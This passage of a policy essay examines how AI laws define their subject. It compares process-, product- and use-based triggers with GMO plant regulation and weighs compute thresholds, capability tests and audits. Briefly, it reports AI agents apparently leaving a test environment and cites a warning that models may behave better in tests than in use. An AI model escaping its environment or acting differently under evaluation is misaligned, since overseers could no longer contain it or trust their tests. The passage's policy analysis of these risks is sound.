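Older laws can fail to cover AI because their drafters assumed that a person would do the harmful act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it had carried out the Hugging Face attack. That law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI does not appear to have told its agents to leave the test environment. American law also makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, including with a protein-design model, but it does not require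 the model's developer to check, before putting the model online, whether it could help someone develop one.

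## Should a law define AI by how it is made, by what it does, or not at all?

Many gaps in AI laws follow from the choice of trigger, and the terms "process-based" and "product-based" from plant law help to sort the options. A list of techniques, like the annex to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, is process-based because it depends on how developers built a system. A compute threshold is also process-based, like a rule that covers irradiated seeds only above a certain dose. A capability test is product-based because it measures what a finished model can do, much as Canadian officials look at what a plant's new trait could do.

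Article 3(1) of the AI Act is harder to classify. In practice, the European Commission's interpretation of "infers" makes the definition depend largely on how a system is made, even though the text reads like a description of what a system does.

Decision-based triggers like Colorado's depend on how a system is used, so they have no close match in the plant debate. The CRISPR barley has the same status under GMO law whether a farmer feeds it to cattle or sells it to a brewer. By contrast, a language model falls outside Colorado's law when someone uses it to write a birthday poem but may fall under it when a landlord uses it to score tenants.

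### The product-based argument applied to AI

The case for regulating plants by their properties rests on three premises:

1. Things that pose equal risks deserve equal treatment.
2. A thing's risks depend on its own properties, whatever method produced it.
3. Developers or regulators can test those properties before release.

The Breakthrough Institute quotes White House policy against "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions across like products developed through different technologies". *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes British government advisers who made a similar complaint about the EU's GMO rules in 2013.

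Equal treatment applies fairly easily to AI. If a regression and a neural network wrongly refuse loans to the same people, those people suffer the same harm. The neural network may need more testing because nobody can tell from its weights how it reaches a decision, but that opacity is a property of the finished model rather than of how it was made.

It is less clear that an AI model's risks depend on its own properties. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that the abilities that make a model a good tutor for children can also make it useful to criminals. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* adds that the risks of a children's story, a legal document and a piece of code have little in common, so a rule about the model alone has to leave out most of what makes each use risky.

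Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025) gives a medical example of how AI's risks depend on its use. Note-taking software for doctors, which seems harmless, may add invented facts to a patient's record, and a doctor who relies on the record is then using the software to make clinical decisions. A plant's risks also depend on where and how farmers grow it, so the difference between AI and plants is one of degree. However, a user can give an AI system a new purpose by typing a sentence, which is impossible with a crop like barley.

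Testing before release is the premise that fits AI worst. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares advanced AI models with medicines, which companies must test before US officials decide whether to allow their sale. A drug is a particular molecule, so officials know what the product is, and they also know most of the harms to look for. For example, decades of research have shown how to detect liver damage and estimate its probability.

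Nobody has a comparable list of harms for a general-purpose model, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training may lead a model to behave better in tests than in use. After release, people may bring out new abilities through fine-tuning, better instructions or software that lets the model use tools.

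*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers often alter their systems without first giving outside testers access. A company may train a model further, make it cheaper to run, or change how several copies of it work together. Automated checks can show outsiders that a model has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

Plant regulators can compare an edited variety with a conventional one. In *Here's a reform roadmap to guide regulators* (2024), the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project argues that a product's risk is much easier to judge relative to the product it replaces than in absolute terms. Regulators can make the same kind of comparison for some AI systems, comparing a self-driving car with human drivers, or a tool that ranks job applicants with the recruiters who used to rank them.

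A general-purpose model has no conventional counterpart, because no earlier product did all the same things. The closest available comparison is an earlier model, and the EU's code of practice has criteria for "similarly safe" models. But such a comparison can show only that the new model is no worse than the old one. If each model is slightly riskier than the last, a series of small, acceptable increases could add up to a large one.

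The product-based argument is therefore strongest for narrow systems such as credit scoring. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that evaluators of a narrow system know what it is meant to do, can test it on that task alone, and can repeat each other's results.

### Defining models by measured capability

Some AI companies already base their precautions on what their systems can do. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their own capability thresholds, above which they strengthen security and controls on release. They apply these thresholds voluntarily, whereas a legal definition also has to work for a company that would rather not be covered.

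*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes defining AI by capability to decide which models and systems outsiders should audit. Its definition covers general-purpose AI whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks, or standard tests, is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". A similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

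Suppose the best benchmark score was 60 a year ago and is 80 today. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* then covers every general-purpose model that scores at least 60. If the best score a year ago had been 79, the threshold would be 79, and a model that scores 70 would not be covered, even though it is just as capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the definition would cover very few systems if progress slowed.

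A moving standard also stops covering a dangerous model once rival models improve enough, and raising a compute threshold can have the same effect. The June 2026 House amendment on artificial general intelligence avoids this by comparing systems with human experts, whose abilities change much more slowly. But it requires expert-level ability across a wide variety of domains, so it would not cover the small biological model.

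General benchmarks would miss that model too. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, so that a model reaching any one of them would be covered. This would improve on a single score, provided that someone tests the specialised models.

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer network has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* also notes that benchmark questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give these models. A law could therefore reasonably treat a positive result as enough to impose duties, but should treat a negative one as provisional.

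If a test result decided whether a law applied, developers would have a strong reason to prefer lenient evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models. It estimates that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. The paper acknowledges that less accurate measures, such as compute, revenue and spending, are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

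### Filtering by process, then testing the product

A law can use an easily measured fact about how developers made a model, such as the amount of computing power they used to train it, to decide which models to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a way to select potentially dangerous models for capability tests, reporting and monitoring. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says compute is most useful as an initial measure.

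*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a compute threshold can trigger an audit or risk assessment before a training run starts. Checking this early matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, whereas someone may steal an unreleased model's weights and use them.

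The AI Act already works partly this way, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about its model's capabilities. The EU's 2026 plant regulation similarly combines process and product criteria.

The main objection to filtering models with a compute threshold is that nobody tests the ones it misses. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of which are dangerous. The threshold selects 50 models for testing, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and testers identify 12 of those 15. Perfect tests would identify all 15, but not the five dangerous models that were never selected. Lowering the threshold might bring in four more dangerous models, but testers might then have to examine 400 models instead of 50.

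The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already misses DeepSeek's R1. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious of three possible levels but warns that it could create unnecessary burdens. That level would cover R1 but not the small biological model.

A better solution is to use several filters, including one for models trained on biological data, and to give regulators the power to designate individual models. Regulators could also test a random sample of the models that no filter catches. This would let them estimate how many dangerous models the filters miss, though it would not find all of them.

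Filters based on training also can't address everything that happens after release. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the compute-threshold rules it examined imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. It describes the thresholds as a useful initial screen, but not a system for governing a model after training.

Requiring further tests after release would help only if regulators enforced the requirement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in the United States in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

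### Comparisons with GMO law

Yusoff compares the AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 and argues that Australia should draw on the Gene Technology Act when it regulates AI in health care. Yusoff uses the biotechnology terms "product trigger" and "process trigger" differently from most of the plant debate. The AI Act has a product trigger in Yusoff's sense because its duties begin when a company brings a finished system to market, while the Australian act has a process trigger because it applies from the first laboratory work. This distinction concerns when a law starts to apply, which is a separate question from whether the law covers things by technique or by properties.

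The Australian act prohibits all work with GMOs unless it fits a permitted category, such as licensed work or listed low-risk work. An independent regulator assesses the risks of licensed work, with advice from technical and ethics committees. Yusoff prefers this approach to the AI Act, which leaves the providers of most high-risk systems to assess their own products. Yusoff argues that early oversight is better suited to risks that are hard to predict.

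Yusoff acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. AI's risks extend beyond health and the environment to matters such as discrimination and accountability, and the number of cases could be much larger. Since 2001, the Australian regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licensing streams and handled just under 15,000 notified low-risk cases, helped by 231 committees inside universities, companies and other institutions. About 650 AI companies are headquartered in Australia, and foreign companies also supply AI there. Yusoff suggests limiting the approach to particular sectors and creating similar committees in places such as hospitals, but concedes that the approach would probably slow innovation.

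Gene technology is also easier to define than AI. The Australian act defines it as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material", with a list of exclusions. This works because biologists largely agree on what genetic material is. The closest equivalent for AI might be "any technique for deriving a model from data". A bank analyst would then need permission to fit the postcard credit formula unless an exemption applied, so the dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI would become a dispute over whether to exempt it.

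*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* uses the EU's GMO rules as a warning, arguing that they led seed producers to replace genetic engineering with radiation and chemicals. But breeders had used those methods for decades before the rules existed, so their continued use is weak evidence that producers were avoiding the rules. The Scotts bluegrass is a better example of avoidance. The Commission based its draft AI law on ordinary product-safety rules, and the law firm Bristows thought this showed it had learned from the GMO directives to leave more room for innovation. Yusoff criticises the AI Act for taking that approach.

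### Regulating without defining AI

Schuett proposes that laws name risky techniques, applications and capabilities instead of "AI". One such rule would cover "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which means learning from examples paired with the correct answers.

Schuett grades each of the three elements against the same six requirements used to grade definitions of AI. Schuett finds all three precise, understandable and practicable, but each alone would leave out some systems that should be regulated, and all except applications would also cover some that should not. Schuett therefore recommends combining the elements.

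If a law requires a system to meet several conditions at once, it is less likely to cover systems it shouldn't, but more likely to miss ones it should cover. In Schuett's example, police could use a facial recognition system without having to follow the regulation if it was built with a technique the definition doesn't include. To avoid this, legislators would need to make some of the conditions alternatives, so that meeting any one of them is enough.

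Schuett's grade for precision is also generous. Schuett says it is easy to tell which technique a system uses, and that a recruitment tool based on "a simple statistical approach" is less risky than one based on supervised learning. But a logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions is both a simple statistical approach and supervised learning. Capabilities can also be hard to define. It is fairly clear whether a robot can move objects, one of Schuett's examples, but much less clear how much help with designing a virus should count as a dangerous capability.

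Aspen Digital's handbook ends with a chapter by Nicholas Garcia on when not to define AI. Garcia argues that AI often makes discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy more common or harder to detect, but rarely creates these problems from nothing. A law aimed at the harm would still apply when the technology changed. Garcia also treats the constant difficulty of defining AI as a sign that it is not a stable category. Companion terms such as "consequential decision" often determine what a law covers, so legislators may sometimes need only those. Colorado moved in this direction when it replaced "artificial intelligence system" with ADMT, although its law still defines a technology.

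The argument is persuasive for harms that don't depend on a particular technology. For example, a rule against demanding repayment of a benefit without evidence of the person's income in each fortnight would have covered Robodebt without anyone having to decide whether the program was AI. It would also have applied to a clerk who averaged the figures by hand.

But Garcia concedes that definitions are often unavoidable, and duties on model developers are the clearest case. When a company starts training a model, there may be no user, no decision and no victim. If legislators want the company to protect the model's weights or test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, they have to specify which models and companies they mean.

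General liability law does not fill this gap well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm and are reluctant to blame the makers of general tools for what other people do with them. A telephone company, for example, is not liable for a crime that its customers plan by phone.

A law can regulate something other than "AI" itself. Leicht recommends regulating what goes into AI development, including data, compute and the companies themselves, partly because rules on products miss models that a company uses only internally. But a law aimed at companies has to specify which ones it covers. The FRONTIER Act does this partly by how much they spend on AI development, so it still has to define AI.

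A law's definition of AI also has to fit the duties the law imposes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of New Mexico's House Bill 60, which defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. A bank could easily list the two factors in the postcard credit formula, but the developer of a chatbot trained on trillions of words has no comparable list.
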